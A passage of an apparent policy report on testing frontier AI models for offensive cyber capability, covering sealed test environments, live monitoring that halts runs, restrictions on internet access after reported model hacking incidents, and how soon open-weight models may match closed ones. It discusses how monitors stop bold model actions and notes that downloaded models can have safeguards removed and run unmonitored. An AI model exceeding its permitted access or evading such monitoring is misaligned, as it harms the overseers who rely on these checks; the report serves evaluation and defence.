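AISI made similar changes during its pause, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how staff design them.

### What a sealed test cannot measure

A human attacker uses the internet to download tools, read documentation and look up known flaws. A model tested offline may fail only because it lacks a tool that any attacker could download in a minute. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that, for this reason, some security experts oppose simply sealing models off. According to the same article, OpenAI plans to monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely as they use online tools, and to alert its safety teams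 to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes.

Sealing a test off from the internet distorts some results more than others. For CTFs and known vulnerabilities, it can make scores more accurate, because agents with web access sometimes look up the answers. For exploit-building tests, the lab can provide most of what the model needs in advance, such as the source code and a debugger. Sealing is a bigger problem for bug hunts and long attacks on networks, because nobody knows beforehand which tools the model will need.

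Comparisons between generations are least reliable when the test rules change from one model to the next. Suppose internet access adds 10 points to every model's score on a cyber range. If the old model scored 40% with internet access and the new one scores 55% without it, the measured gain is 15 points, but it would be 25 if both had been tested online. The evaluator can correct this by retesting the old model without internet access, if the developer still makes that model available. Both scores will still understate what an attacker with an internet connection could do.

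As a compromise, AISI controls network access in detail instead of removing it entirely. A range could, for example, allow downloads from an approved list of sites but block posting messages or creating accounts. Copies of common tools and manuals inside the sealed network would serve much the same purpose. Neither measure covers everything an attacker might look up, but running the same model on a few harmless tasks, with and without the restrictions, would give a rough estimate of how much they reduce its performance.

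When a monitor stops a run, evaluators can't tell whether the model would have succeeded. If a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, fails in 25 and has 15 stopped, its success rate without the monitor would have been between 60% and 75%. A model that takes bolder actions will have more runs stopped, so counting them as failures could hide part of a jump. Evaluators should report stopped runs separately.

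OpenAI has since extended the restrictions to training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company announced the change on 23 October, after a series of incidents. The change may make early detection slightly harder, because success rates during training will now measure offline performance. If a new model is much better at finding and using information online, the lab might not see this until it runs separate tests.

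### How long a warning lasts

A developer can limit who uses its model, but eventually someone will release a comparable one that anybody can download. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI considers the 7-month figure weaker evidence than the 4-month one because it comes from only a few cyber ranges.

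If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, counted from the release dates, they would match Mythos Preview's offensive capability between August and November 2026, and Astra's between January and April 2027. OpenAI's announcement on 7 August gave defenders almost a month more to prepare. They learned little from it about which flaws to repair, but they could start looking for weak points and speeding up their patching.

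These dates may be too early. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the jumps of April 2026. If they only continue at the old rate, they must make up the jump as well as the ordinary lag, so matching a model that was 7 months ahead of the trend would take 11 to 14 months. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that they expected models like Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, or roughly 7 to 13 months after that model's release. A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI in July found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer had said it would release the weights, still trailed the leading closed US models.

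The lag measures only how long it takes for an open-weight model to do the same things, and the price may fall further. AISI estimated that a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was well behind the other two on The Last Ones, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards and run it where no developer can monitor them.
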